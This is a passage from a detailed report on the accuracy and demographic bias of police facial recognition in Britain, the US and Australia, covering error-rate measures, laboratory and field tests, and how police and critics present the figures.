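The police do not appear to have returned to the strict setting. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by a seller of face comparison software, cites police inspectors as saying that 74% of the 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to March 2026 returned at least one possible match, compared with 56% in 2024. The two percentages may not measure the same thing, but if they do, the police are now using a looser setting, a larger database or different pictures. Bot Mutiny's *UK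 Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the *Guardian*'s account, reports that the inspectors also found the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, and that they criticised how some officers used the results.

### The Idemia replacement

The Home Office responded to the dispute by choosing a different algorithm, made by Idemia. Its *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test explains that the choice followed an open competition, which took account of how the bidders' software performed in the Home Office's test environment. The National Physical Laboratory then ran Idemia's algorithm on the photographs it had used for Cognitec's and published the results in *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025).

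With no threshold, Idemia's new software ranked the right face first in all 3,513 searches. The right faces scored between 3981 and 18,922, on a different scale from Cognitec's, and the highest score for a wrong face was 3051. On these pictures, any threshold from 3052 to 3981 therefore gives a TPIR of 100% and an FPIR of 0% for every ethnicity, sex and age band. Cognitec's scores for right and wrong faces overlapped, so every threshold either missed some right faces or returned some wrong ones.

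Outside that range, the familiar pattern returns in a milder form. At a threshold of 2010, the overall FPIR was 5%, with 3.8% for white men and 9.1% for Black women. The laboratory found a statistically significant difference only by age. At a threshold of 7727, the software missed the right face 5% of the time overall and 9.8% of the time for Black women. Idemia's replacement software is fairer than Cognitec's even at similar overall error rates, which is the best basis for comparing them. Cognitec's software, with an overall FPIR of 2.7%, had rates of 0.04% for white subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects. Idemia's, with an overall FPIR of 2.0%, had rates of 1.5% and 2.4%.

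The perfect score comes from 401 volunteers, and finding no errors among them is compatible with a problem affecting up to about 0.7% of similar people. The laboratory also found the safe range of thresholds by looking at the scores of these same pictures. On CCTV stills, correct matches would score lower and could overlap with the scores for strangers again. The laboratory also left out comparisons between a pair of identical twins. The software never mistook one for the other, but their scores against each other were as high as those for two pictures of the same person.

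In 2025 the Home Office said only that the algorithm can be used at settings with no significant demographic variation. It would choose the settings from the laboratory's results and "other available sources", and monitor the system in use. The police could later change the settings nationally as operational policy, as they had done with Cognitec's algorithm in 2024. By November 2026 the Home Office had dropped the condition about settings. Its *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) described the new retrospective algorithm, without naming its maker, as "proven to be highly accurate and without bias". No algorithm is highly accurate and unbiased at every threshold, and NPL's tables show bias in this one at settings on either side of the safe range.

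The replacement is also late. In December 2025 the Home Office expected to test it in operation early in 2026 and have it running that year. According to the November 2026 announcement, forces would be able to roll it out "from next year". The government also plans a law requiring independent tests for bias by age, sex and race in any technology police use. Whether such a test would have caught the 2024 problem depends on whether the law covers the threshold police use as well as the software.

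### Amazon and the members of Congress

The ACLU and Amazon had argued over the same question seven years earlier, after the ACLU tested Amazon's Rekognition software. The software wrongly matched 28 of the 535 members of Congress, an FPIR of about 5%, which is a fair estimate for that database of arrest photographs at the default threshold of 80%. The ACLU did not measure the TPIR, so it could not say how much a stricter threshold would have lowered it.

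The ACLU also reported that nearly 40% of the wrong matches were people of colour, who made up about 20% of Congress. That is 11 people, where an even spread would give five or six. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only once or twice in 100 tests. The bias was therefore probably real, but the test could not show how much of it came from the software, because the mix of faces in the arrest photographs would also affect who was wrongly matched.

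Amazon replied that police should set the threshold to at least 99%. It compared the members of Congress with more than 850,000 faces at that setting and found no false matches, which is good evidence that the 5% came from the threshold. But Amazon did not report how many correct matches its software would miss at 99%, and a detective would need that figure to follow its advice. In the Cognitec test, the setting with no false matches missed 8% of the correct matches even with good photographs.

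Amazon and the ACLU were both right about the software, but they disagreed about how police would use it. Amazon assumed that police would follow its recommendation, while the ACLU assumed that many would leave the default alone. The evidence favours the ACLU. The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, a police customer that Amazon had promoted, told the news site Gizmodo in 2019 that it set no threshold. British forces were specifically warned about bias and ordered to use a stricter setting, but they got the order withdrawn within about a month. Amazon could have made 99% the default for police accounts, or refused to run their searches below it.

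In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition, with an exception for organisations that look for trafficking victims and missing children. In the announcement, Amazon asked for stronger government regulation but did not mention accuracy or thresholds. It extended the moratorium until further notice in May 2021.

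## False alerts per face scanned and false alerts per alert

The threshold determines how many mistakes a system makes, but those mistakes can look more or less serious depending on whether they are divided by the number of faces scanned or the number of alerts. In February 2020 London's Metropolitan Police scanned about 8,600 faces at Oxford Circus. The software raised eight alerts, seven of them for the wrong person. The police could say that the system wrongly flagged fewer than one passer-by in 1,000 (seven in 8,600, or 0.08%), while campaigners could say that its alerts were nearly always wrong (seven in eight, or 87.5%).

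Both rates are correct. They differ by a factor equal to the number of faces scanned per alert, which was 1,075 that day. A force can widen the gap without changing the software by moving the camera to a place where a smaller share of passers-by are on the watchlist.

| | Oxford Circus, February 2020 | All deployments, September 2024 to September 2025 | All deployments, 6 January to 16 October 2026 |
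|---|---|---|---|
| Faces scanned | about 8,600 | 3,147,436 | 4,646,590 |
| Alerts | 8 | 2,077 | 2,878 |
| False alerts | 7 | 10 | 17 |
| False alerts per face | 0.08% | 0.0003% | 0.0004% |
| False alerts per alert | 87.5% | 0.48% | 0.59% |

The middle column covers 203 deployments, as reported in Jacques's *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report* (2025). The Metropolitan Police's press release, *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), gives the 0.0003% and calls it "exceptionally low". It leaves out the 0.48%, although that figure is also very good. The last column sums the 295 rows in the Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), a public list of counts for each deployment.

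The 2026 list classes 49 alerts as true but unconfirmed. If all 49 were wrong, false alerts would make up 2.3% of the total instead of 0.6%. The list leaves seven alerts in Bromley on 29 September out of its columns for true and false alerts. For Uxbridge on 1 October, it gives the rate of one false alert among 12,308 faces as 0.00008%, a hundredth of the correct figure.

The face counts are estimates, and they vary much more than the alert counts. On Wood Green's high road, the software raised 22 alerts from 31,360 faces on 18 March and 15 alerts from 4,324 faces on 16 September, in sessions of about five hours each. Either the crowd was six-sevenths smaller in September or the force had changed how it counted faces. This uncertainty affects the rate of false alerts per face scanned but not the rate per alert.

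### Why most alerts can be wrong when few mistakes occur

Take a crowd of N people, of whom a share p are on the watchlist. The system correctly flags N × p × TPIR of the listed people. It wrongly flags N × (1 − p) × FPIR of the others. In the positive predictive value (PPV), N cancels out:

PPV = (p × TPIR) ÷ (p × TPIR + (1 − p) × FPIR)

Suppose 100,000 people walk past a system with a TPIR of 90% and an FPIR of 0.1%, and only the number of them on the watchlist varies.

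| Listed people in the crowd | Correct alerts | False alerts | False alerts per face | Share of alerts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 900 | 99 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 100 | 90 | 100 | 0.1% | 53% |
| 10 | 9 | 100 | 0.1% | 92% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 100 | 0.1% | 99% |

The number of false alerts hardly changes from row to row, because almost everybody in the crowd is unlisted, but the number of correct alerts falls with the listed share. Half the alerts are wrong when the listed share of the crowd is about FPIR ÷ TPIR, which in this example is one person in 900. At the same TPIR, a force that expects one listed person in 10,000 would need an FPIR below about 0.009% for most of its alerts to be right.

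The share of alerts that are false depends heavily on the error rate per face scanned. In London in 2024–25, there were 2,067 correct alerts, about one for every 1,500 faces. At the 2020 Oxford Circus error rate, the same crowd would also have set off about 2,560 false alerts, and 55% of all alerts would have been false.

### The disputes of 2018 and 2019

In 2018 the campaign group Big Brother Watch put the failure rate of the Metropolitan Police's system at 98%, and said the force had misidentified 95 people at the 2017 Notting Hill Carnival, according to ITPro's *Facial recognition technology is "dangerously inaccurate"*. The 98% is the share of alerts that were wrong. ITPro writes in its opening sentence that the police misidentify innocent people "more than nine times out of 10", which readers could easily take to mean that the software flagged nine out of ten innocent passers-by.

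South Wales Police disclosed in answer to a records request that their system had raised 2,685 alerts at 15 events, of which 2,451 (91%) were false, according to The Verge Today. Most of the alerts came from the 2017 Champions League final, which had 2,470 alerts and 173 correct matches. In a press release, the force claimed 2,000 positive matches and 450 arrests over nine months. The higher match count may have included searches of stored images, which South Wales ran as a separate system, but the journalists had to ask the force to explain the difference.

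A year later, Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex published an independent study of the Metropolitan Police's trials. They followed 42 alerts. Officers dismissed 16 after looking at the pictures and lost four people in the crowd. They stopped the other 22 people, 14 of whom were the wrong person. Newspapers reported an error rate of 81%, because officers had confirmed only eight of the 42 matches as correct.

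The force objected to the method and preferred to divide the errors by every face the system had processed, which gave an error rate of 0.1%. The two rates are compatible, but the 81% counts the 16 dismissed alerts and the four lost people as errors, although nobody established who they were. Counting only the people whom officers stopped gives 64%, a figure still cited in 2026, for example in CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Technology and False Arrest* (2026). Both the 81% and the 64% are rough because there were so few alerts.

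### What changed between the trials and now

Since then, the share of London alerts that are wrong has fallen from more than half to fewer than one in 100. Between the Oxford Circus deployment in 2020 and the year to September 2025, false alerts per face fell about 250-fold, while correct alerts per face rose about sixfold. The sixfold figure is uncertain because there was only one correct alert at Oxford Circus, but most of the improvement clearly came from fewer false alerts per face. Under the formula, PPV also rises when the watchlist includes more people who are likely to walk past, but this seems to have contributed less.

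The force now uses a newer version of its NEC software and a threshold of 0.64, the value given in every row of the 2026 list. We cannot tell from the published counts how much of the improvement came from each.

The four Oxford Circus deployments in the 2026 list can be compared with the 2020 results from the same place. The cameras scanned about 152,000 faces and raised 38 alerts. The police classed none as false and two as true but unconfirmed. At the 2020 rate of false alerts per face scanned, there would have been about 124 false alerts. The percentages from 2018 and 2019 were a fair criticism of the system at the time, but they no longer describe the one London uses now.

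Critics have also questioned what counts as success. Big Brother Watch (2025) pointed out that most of the people flagged in the year to September 2025 were not wanted for arrest. The 962 arrests were only 46% of the 2,077 alerts. But an alert can be correct without leading to an arrest, because the watchlist also includes people the police want to check on, such as sex offenders under court orders. In the 2026 list, arrests come to about 52% of alerts.

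Zoë Garbett, a Green Party member of the London Assembly, used the per-face denominator to criticise the police. Computer Weekly reports her calculation that 804 arrests from nearly two million faces scanned in 2024 was a rate of 0.04%. That figure mostly reflects how rare wanted people are on a London street. It may help in judging whether the scanning is worthwhile, but it doesn't measure the software's accuracy, just as the police's 0.0003% doesn't measure how far to trust an alert.

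### Eight of the ten false alerts

Eight of the ten people the London system wrongly flagged in the year to September 2025 were Black, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* (2025). The Metropolitan Police replied that this was "based on a very small sample size" and that any demographic imbalances were "not statistically significant". Big Brother Watch called the figure "disturbing".

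Whether eight Black people out of ten false alerts is statistically significant depends on the racial makeup of the people scanned, but the force deletes the biometric data of everyone who does not set off an alert. If the software were equally likely to flag anyone by mistake, eight or more out of ten would be significant by the usual test unless at least about 44% of the people scanned were Black. In the 2021 census, about 14% of Londoners were Black, as were about 27% of people in Lewisham, the borough with the highest share. If 27% of the people scanned were Black, the chance of eight or more would be below one in 1,000.

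The racial makeup of the crowds may have differed from the census. South West Londoner reports that the force attributes demographic imbalances in its alerts to deploying in crime hotspots, which often overlap with deprived communities. The article objects that arrests from live facial recognition do not follow the distribution of offences across London. Crowds that were 44% Black across more than three million faces would also be hard to explain by location alone, since the vans went to the West End and the outer suburbs too.

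The imbalance is therefore probably real, but ten cases are too few to establish its size or cause. They are compatible with Black people receiving anywhere from 44% to 97% of false alerts in the long run. The software may be worse at telling Black faces apart, or the watchlist may contain many Black people. False matches usually link people of the same ethnicity, so such a watchlist would give Black passers-by more chances of resembling somebody on it. Either way, more of the mistakes fall on innocent Black Londoners, though the risk to each person per scan is very small. Adding the 17 false alerts of 2026 would nearly triple the sample, but the public list doesn't give ethnicity.

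Officers did not stop four of the ten people, and spoke to the other six for under five minutes. The Metropolitan Police says in *Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots* that no false alert has ever led to an arrest. Shaun Thompson, who is suing the force over a stop that followed a false alert in February 2024, told the BBC that the experience was "intimidating".

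### The people nobody noticed

Neither false alert rate includes misses. If the London system had a TPIR of 90%, its 2,067 correct alerts would mean that listed people had passed the cameras about 2,300 times and that it had missed about 230 of those passes. If the TPIR were 50%, it would have missed about 2,067. In both cases, the false alert rates would be 0.0003% of faces scanned and 0.48% of alerts.

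Measuring misses requires field tests with known people, like the National Physical Laboratory's. The College of Policing warns forces and vendors not to pursue a high true positive identification rate (TPIR) by accepting more false alerts. Conversely, a force that publishes only false alerts can improve its figures by raising the threshold, and outsiders will not see the extra misses.

Two recent London trials had almost the same rate of false alerts per face scanned but very different numbers of arrests. Police Professional's *MPS plans static LFR rollout in the West End* describes a pilot of fixed cameras in Croydon between October 2025 and March 2026. More than 470,000 people passed the cameras, and the police made 173 arrests and recorded one false alert. Liang (2026), *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, reports that London's rail police scanned more than 500,000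 faces in a £320,000 trial, also with one false match, but made no arrests directly from the technology.

Both trials had a false alert rate of about 0.0002% per face, which is lower than the Metropolitan Police's figure for the whole of London. A camera that never raised an alert would have a rate of 0%. The rail trial may have failed because few wanted people used those stations, the watchlist was unsuitable, or the cameras missed people who were on it. The false match count doesn't show which explanation is correct.

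### The Western Australia trial

Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* (2026) reports on a trial that ran from 22 June to 31 October, with 100 deployments at 43 locations. The cameras scanned 1,380,882 faces and raised 292 alerts, nine of them incorrect. The page divides the incorrect alerts by the number of faces scanned to give an error rate of 0.00065%, "reflecting a high level of system accuracy".

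According to CaraComp, critics objected that counting everyone scanned makes the error rate look tiny, because most of those people were not on the watchlist. They wanted to know how often the system's alerts were correct. The police page does not include this figure, but its counts show that nine of 292 alerts (3.1%) were false, so about 97% were correct.

Electronic Frontiers Australia, a digital rights group, gives an example in which police scan 100,000 people for one suspect, the false positive rate is 0.1%, and 99% of alerts are wrong. The arithmetic is right and matches the last row of the table above, but the trial had a false alert rate about 150 times lower and produced about 20 correct alerts per 100,000 faces. The group has a stronger complaint, that police do not publish audited results from live use. Western Australia's police did publish their counts, but these are the force's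 own figures.

Western Australia's false alert rate per face was twice London's for 2024–25, but with so few errors that difference could easily be chance. Its false alert rate per alert was more than six times London's, which is too large a difference to put down to chance. Most of that gap arises because the Australian cameras raised only about a third as many correct alerts per face. At the Perth Royal Show they scanned 223,749 faces and raised 15 alerts, so a single false alert there would have been 7% of the alerts and 0.0004% of the faces.

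The share of wrong alerts was higher early in the trial, when two of 33 were wrong, according to Biometric Update's *Western Australia’s LFR trial draws criticism over privacy risks, limited consultation*. By the end, police had made 122 arrests and identified 146 registered sex offenders. Police commissioner Col Blanch said officers had spoken to all nine people flagged by mistake, and none had been arrested or complained.

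The force supports its accuracy claim with tests by the National Physical Laboratory and NIST. Those tests assessed software in other settings, without the trial's cameras, crowds or watchlist. The force does not name its supplier, but Biometric Update found signs that the software is NEC's, including a logo in a police video. On its web page, the force calls the threshold "conservative" but does not give the number. It will next evaluate the trial internally, but the system deleted the data of everyone who set off no alert, so the police cannot count the listed people it missed.

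## Field tests that plant known people in the crowd

Police records do not show how many wanted people a street camera missed, so testers measure this by sending people whose identities they know past the camera. The National Physical Laboratory did this for the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police in 2022. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) reported the results, which British forces still cite when they say that live facial recognition is accurate and fair.

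### Logged walks and replayed video

The volunteers were about 400 actors, extras and police cadets aged 12 to 76. (The count is 405 in Mansfield and 401 in the laboratory's later reports.) They mixed with shoppers at five real police deployments, three on Oxford Street, one at Piccadilly Circus and one in Cardiff. Each wore a lanyard with a barcode, which staff scanned after every walk past the cameras, so the laboratory had a log of who passed and when. Most volunteers made ten walks, and the log contains 3,988.

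The police left the volunteers off the day's watchlist because alerts for them would have interrupted the operation. They saved the video, and the laboratory later replayed it against its own watchlists. In one run, the watchlist held a custody-style photograph of each volunteer and about 178,000 real custody images. The true positive identification rate (TPIR) is the share of logged walks that set off a correct alert in this run. In another run, the laboratory removed the volunteers' photographs and counted any alert for a volunteer as false to calculate the false positive identification rate (FPIR). It ignored alerts for the passing public because it did not know their true identities.

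The laboratory had to check even the volunteers' ground truth, because the custody images came from the Metropolitan Police's files and could include a volunteer. Six comparisons scored suspiciously high. After checking the personal details, the laboratory removed four people from the custody set.

The custody images showed equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women, and the watchlist was about 20 times as long as any the police had used. On a list of normal length, 4,000 walks would have produced about one false alert, too few to compare groups.

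### From 178,000 images to 10,000

To estimate the FPIR on a realistic watchlist, the laboratory scales its result down:

FPIR(cN, T) ≈ c × FPIR(N, T)

Here N is the number of images on the shorter list, T is the match threshold, and c is how many times longer the test list was. The formula works because each extra image adds a tiny chance of a false match, and tiny chances can be summed. It fails once the FPIR is large.

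At a threshold of 0.60, 12 of about 4,000 walks set off a false alert, or 0.30%. The test list was 17.8 times as long as a list of 10,000, so the expected FPIR on a list of 10,000 is 0.30% ÷ 17.8, or 0.017%, which is about one false alert per 6,000 people. On a list of 1,000, it is about one per 60,000. The TPIR needs no scaling, because a longer list hardly changes the chance of finding a face that is on it.

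The formula also assumes that the shorter list has the same mix of faces as the test list, but no real watchlist has equal numbers from six groups. Mansfield therefore made a second estimate from searches with still photographs, weighting the custody images to match the mix of people arrested in London. With a list of 10,000 and a threshold of 0.60, the FPIR was between one in 4,300 and one in 4,700 for Black men, Black women and Asian men, and below one in 10,000 for Asian women and white people.

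### NeoFace in the street

The software was version 4 of NEC's NeoFace. The "adjusted" row gives the results of a second run in which the laboratory relaxed the settings for which faces in the video were good enough to compare.

| Threshold | TPIR | FPIR, 178,000 images | FPIR, scaled to 10,000 | Volunteers falsely matched (Asian, Black, white) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 79% | 0.00% | under 0.004% | 0 |
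| 0.62 | 82% | 0.05% | under 0.004% | 1 (0, 1, 0) |
| 0.60 | 85% | 0.25% | 0.014% | 6 (2, 4, 0) |
| 0.60, adjusted | 89% | 0.30% | 0.017% | 7 (4, 3, 0) |
| 0.58 | 88% | 0.48% | 0.027% | 15 (4, 11, 0) |
| 0.56 | 94% | 1.15% | 0.065% | 33 (8, 22, 3) |

The published TPIR is 89%, and the FPIR is about one in 6,000. Earlier versions of the software achieved 72% and one in 1,000 in trials between 2016 and 2019. The real improvement in false alerts is more than sixfold, because the earlier trials used watchlists of only 2,000 to 4,000 images. With 10,000 images, the old software would have raised a false alert for roughly one person in 200 to 400, so the new version cut the rate by a factor of 15 to 30.

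The 89% needs more caution because it comes from the adjusted run, and the laboratory chose the adjustments after seeing how the software did on the same video. Such adjustments can make a large difference, as they did in Cardiff. On a day when the temperature reached 33°C, the heat broke the cameras there, and the police put up a replacement without the usual fine-tuning. The TPIR fell sharply. It improved when the laboratory reran the video with settings that accepted smaller and less frontal faces, but the officers on the street that day did not have the improved results.

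At the Metropolitan Police's current threshold of 0.64, the true-positive identification rate (TPIR) in the test was 79%, or perhaps a few percentage points higher with the adjusted settings. At 79%, the force's 2,067 correct alerts in 2024–25 would imply about 550 misses.

Street conditions caused most of the misses. When the laboratory searched for the same volunteers using still photographs, NeoFace ranked the right person first every time. The right face scored below 0.653 in only 13 of about 4,000 searches, so a threshold of 0.60 would have missed at most 0.3% of them, compared with 11% in the street. The TPIR was 91% when fewer than about 70 people a minute were walking towards the camera and 85% when there were more. On the busiest day, the TPIR was 91% for volunteers taller than 170 cm and 77% for shorter ones, probably because other people blocked the camera's view of them.

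Crowding also makes the results by age harder to interpret. The TPIR was 84% for people under 21 and 93% for those over 42, but most of the under-21s were cadets who all came on the busiest day. The TPIR for each deployment ranged from 83% on that day to 94% in Cardiff.

### Seven people and the claim of no bias

At 0.60, the threshold used for the headline result, seven volunteers set off all 12 false alerts. Four were Asian, three were Black and none was white. Mansfield found no statistically significant imbalance between groups at that threshold. By convention, a difference is significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology*, the police summary from Science & Technology in Policing, says that the software has settings with "no statistical significance between demographic performance". The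 Metropolitan Police went further and told the public that its system was free of bias.

In August 2025, Pete Fussey, who had co-written the 2019 study of the London trials, said the laboratory's report did not support this. He called seven false matches "a weak statistical basis to make universal claims", as quoted in Biometric Update's *Police claims on live facial recognition bias not supported by facts*. He also said the laboratory had not assessed false matches at 0.64, the setting the force uses, but Mansfield did test that setting and found none. Seven people are still too few to rule out bias at 0.60.

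The test had little *statistical power*, the chance of detecting a difference that really exists. Suppose the software falsely matched 1% of white people and 2% of Black people. With 170 white and 111 Black volunteers, the laboratory would expect about two false matches in each group. It would find a significant difference at most one time in ten, so a result of "not significant" was very likely even with double the error rate for Black people.

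Testers usually aim for an 80% chance of detecting a difference. For this example, they would need about 2,300 people in each group, and around 70 people in total would be falsely matched, instead of seven. If the true rate for Black people were three times as high, about 760 in each group would be enough. Extra walks by the same volunteers would add little, because someone who resembles a face on the list does so on every walk.

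The seven cases do hint at bias. White volunteers made 45% of the walks, so if ethnicity made no difference, the chance that all seven would be Asian or Black is 0.55⁷, or about 1.5%. That is below the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, but the result depends on the test used. In its later report, the laboratory describes calculating an error rate for each volunteer and comparing the group averages, a method in which one person with several false alerts adds a lot of noise.

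Results at lower thresholds support the same conclusion. At 0.56, 22 of the 33 people falsely matched were Black, although Black volunteers made only 29% of the walks, and Mansfield found that imbalance significant. He expects that any threshold low enough to produce more false alerts will produce them disproportionately for Black and Asian people. Raising the threshold probably makes false alerts rarer without distributing them more evenly. That would be consistent with London's record in the year to September 2025, when eight of the ten people who triggered false alerts were Black.

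No volunteer test could settle whether false alert rates differ between groups at the force's current setting. Live use in London produces about three false alerts per million faces, so detecting a doubling of that rate for one group would require about eight million people from each group.

Statistical power also matters for missed matches. NeoFace found Black women on 83% of their walks past the cameras and everyone else on 90%. If the software worked equally well for both groups, chance would produce a gap that large 5.1% of the time. The gap narrowly missed statistical significance, and the laboratory called the software equitable. The result doesn't justify that conclusion, but it doesn't prove that the software works less well for Black women either, because the laboratory compared many groups and one result near the threshold is to be expected.

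### Corsight on the same video

The National Physical Laboratory kept the video and the log, so it can run other software on the same walks. Its *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) reports such a test of the software Essex Police uses. Corsight scores similarity on a different scale, and Essex Police uses a threshold of 55.

| Threshold | TPIR | False alerts, of 3,988 walks | Volunteers falsely matched | FPIR, Black volunteers | FPIR, white volunteers |
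|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 48 | 27 | 3.52% | 0.12% |
| 50 | 91.7% | 21 | 10 | 1.71% | 0.00% |
| 55 | 89.3% | 7 | 3 | 0.54% | 0.00% |
| 60 | 86.7% | 2 | 1 | 0.18% | 0.00% |
| 63 | 83.1% | 0 | 0 | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Corsight's headline result is a TPIR of 89% and an FPIR of one in 5,700. Both figures are close to NeoFace's, but the FPIRs aren't directly comparable because the laboratory scaled Corsight's to a watchlist of 18,000 images and NeoFace's to 10,000. On the full test list, Corsight's FPIR was 0.17% and NeoFace's was 0.30%. Corsight falsely matched three people and NeoFace seven, so that difference could be chance.

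The laboratory judged the software equitable at a threshold of 55, where only three people drew false alerts, an Asian man, a Black man and a Black woman. At 50 and below, the differences between groups became significant, and whether the software passed depended on the length of the watchlist. The laboratory applied the College of Policing's guideline, that the FPIR should be under one in 1,000, to Black women, the group with the most false alerts. At a threshold of 50, their FPIR was 2.67% on the full list. Scaled to a list of 18,000 images, it was about one in 375, which fails the guideline. Scaled to 1,800 images, it was about one in 3,700, which passes. On the shorter list, the software first failed at a threshold of 40.

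Under this rule, the same software at the same setting counts as unfair with a long watchlist and fair with a short one, although the ratio between the groups' false-alert rates is the same. The rule is defensible because a passer-by cares about the chance of a wrongful stop. But "equitable" here means only that few people in the worst-affected group will get a false alert, even if their rate is higher than that of other groups.

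### What the video leaves out

All five days were bright and sunny, so the system was not tested in rain or darkness. The volunteers were also easier to recognise than many wanted people would be. Staff told them not to look down at their phones as they approached the camera, and the laboratory had photographed them for the watchlist on the same day or the day before. A real custody picture may be years old. Compression of the saved video, however, may have lowered the scores.

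No officer reviewed the alerts. The test therefore cannot show how many false ones an operator would have dismissed, or how many correct ones.

Each result also applies only to the version of the product that was tested. In an early impact assessment, Essex Police said it would set its threshold "at 0.6 or above" to treat ethnic groups fairly. According to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*, the campaign group Big Brother Watch pointed out that this number came from the test of NEC's software, which Essex does not use.

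The laboratory has tested NeoFace, Corsight and (with photographs only) Cognitec and Idemia on the same faces. This makes the products easier to compare, but anything unusual about the group carries over from one test to the next. In both street tests, a Black woman in her twenties, possibly the same woman, was the last volunteer still setting off false alerts as the threshold rose.

### The Essex study

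In February 2025, University of Cambridge researchers ran a second test of Essex Police's Corsight software, in which 188 actors walked past the cameras on marked police vans in Chelmsford during live deployments. The study was published in March 2026, within days of the laboratory's. At the same threshold of 55, the system correctly identified 50.7% of the people on the watchlist, according to Biometric Update, compared with 89% in the laboratory's test.

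Essex Police had recorded about 350 correct alerts by February 2026, which would imply about 40 misses at a TPIR of 89% and about 340 at 50.7%.

The force already had some evidence of its own in *Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026), its review of how the system affects different groups. The review describes a replay of video from a deployment in Southend in October 2024. The live system had raised five alerts, one of them false. When officers lowered the threshold to 40 for the replay, the system raised four more, and all four appeared by eye to be people on the watchlist. If so, the live system had found four people and missed at least four. Eight people is a small sample, but the result is closer to Cambridge's figure than to the laboratory's.

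Nobody has explained the difference. The laboratory's results varied only from 84% to 93% between days, so ordinary changes in crowd and location seem too small to account for it. The cameras, the February light, the watchlist photographs and the software version could each have contributed. Essex's Data Ethics Committee (2025) advised the force to bring the two teams together to work out why their results differed.

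The studies differ less over ethnicity than the press coverage suggested. In the Cambridge test, the system would find about ten more Black people than white people if the watchlist held 100 of each, and the ethnic difference was significant. In the laboratory's test, the TPIR was 94% for Black men and 86% for white men, which was not a significant difference. Both gaps run in the same direction, and there is less room for a gap when software finds nearly everybody. The laboratory also notes that more Black volunteers attended on the day with the best results. The gap is probably real, though its size is uncertain. Matt Bland, one of the Cambridge researchers, told Wilding and Booth (*Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*) that an offender passing cameras set up as in Essex is more likely to be identified if Black.

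False matches were rare in Chelmsford, but four of the six people misidentified were Black. According to Briefly's *UK cops suspend live facial recog as study finds racial bias*, Black people accounted for 536 of the 2,251 observations, and the researchers thought chance alone was unlikely to explain the imbalance, though they called it "suggestive rather than conclusive". If ethnicity made no difference, the chance of four or more of the six being Black would be about 3%. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) nevertheless states that neither study found evidence of disproportionate false identification, which is hard to reconcile with the Cambridge report or with the laboratory's results at thresholds of 50 and below.

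Essex Police stopped its deployments on 26 August 2025. Jennings links the pause to three false alerts in the preceding nine days and to the Cambridge findings. The Cambridge researchers thought the force could safely lower its threshold. Paul Taylor, the national Police Chief Scientific Adviser, interpreted the laboratory's figures for the force and advised against going below 50 or above 55. He said moving from 55 to 51 would find 1.7% more listed people, which might not justify a 0.23% increase in false alarms. That calculation relies on the laboratory's video, in which the system already finds 89% of listed people at a threshold of 55. If the system finds half of them at that threshold in Essex, the gain from lowering it could be much larger.

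The force kept the setting at 55 and resumed live facial recognition in April 2026. By then Corsight had told it that changes to the algorithm had reduced the disparity, so the two studies may not describe the software now in use. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* reports a company announcement that the system had since scanned 353,000 faces without a false match. The announcement does not include a new TPIR.

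## From a match to an arrest: image quality and human review

In a retrospective search, an investigator chooses a picture to submit, the software returns a list of faces, and a reviewer picks one or rejects them all. Officers then look for other evidence, often by showing a witness a line-up, before they arrest anyone. Each step can add or remove mistakes, but a laboratory test covers only the software, so the error rate of the whole procedure can be far higher or lower than the algorithm's.

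Suppose police submit 1,000 pictures, 400 of which show someone in the reference database. The software lists the right face in 360 of those 400 searches, so its true positive identification rate (TPIR) is 90%. These numbers and the reviewer's choices below are invented.

| | Searches | Picks the right face | Picks a wrong face | Rejects the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right face on the list | 360 | 270 | 36 | 54 |
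| Right face not on the list | 640 | 0 | 128 | 512 |
| Total | 1,000 | 270 | 164 | 566 |

The reviewer prevents many errors by rejecting 512 of the 640 lists that do not contain the right person, but also misses the right face in 90 of the 360 lists that do. With review, the procedure finds 68% of the people in the database instead of 90%, and 164 of its 434 leads (38%) name the wrong person.

The enquiries that follow matter at least as much. If they clear nine in ten of the 164 people wrongly named, about 16 remain suspects. If officers skip them for a third of these leads, about 66 remain, four times as many, even with the same software and reviewer.

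### The picture that goes in

An investigator with a poor picture may edit it or search with a different one. *Garbage In, Garbage Out* (2019), by Clare Garvie of Georgetown University's law school, describes a 2017 case in New York. Police had a pixelated image of a man stealing beer from a pharmacy, and a search with it returned nothing useful. A detective thought the man looked like the actor Woody Harrelson, so the police searched with a photograph of Harrelson and arrested someone from the resulting list. Garvie also found that police edited probe images, for example by pasting another person's closed mouth over an open one or by mirroring half a face to replace the missing half.

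An algorithm's published error rates do not apply when police search with a lookalike's photo or an edited one. In the beer case, the similarity scores measured how much people in the database resembled Harrelson. A perfect algorithm would have returned only Harrelson, or nobody if he was not in the database. Pasting a stranger's mouth onto a suspect's photo has a similar but smaller effect, because part of the score then depends on the stranger's features.

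New York police were still using stand-ins in 2025. According to CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Systems* (2026), the city's Department of Investigation found that police investigators had searched with public photographs of well-known people, against police policy.

In Britain, auditors found that police had submitted blurred pictures and pictures showing several faces, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Facial Recognition Wrongful Arrest Risk, HMICFRS* (2026). Blur lowers the right person's match score, and when a picture shows several faces, the software may search for a bystander.

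### Scotland's 2%

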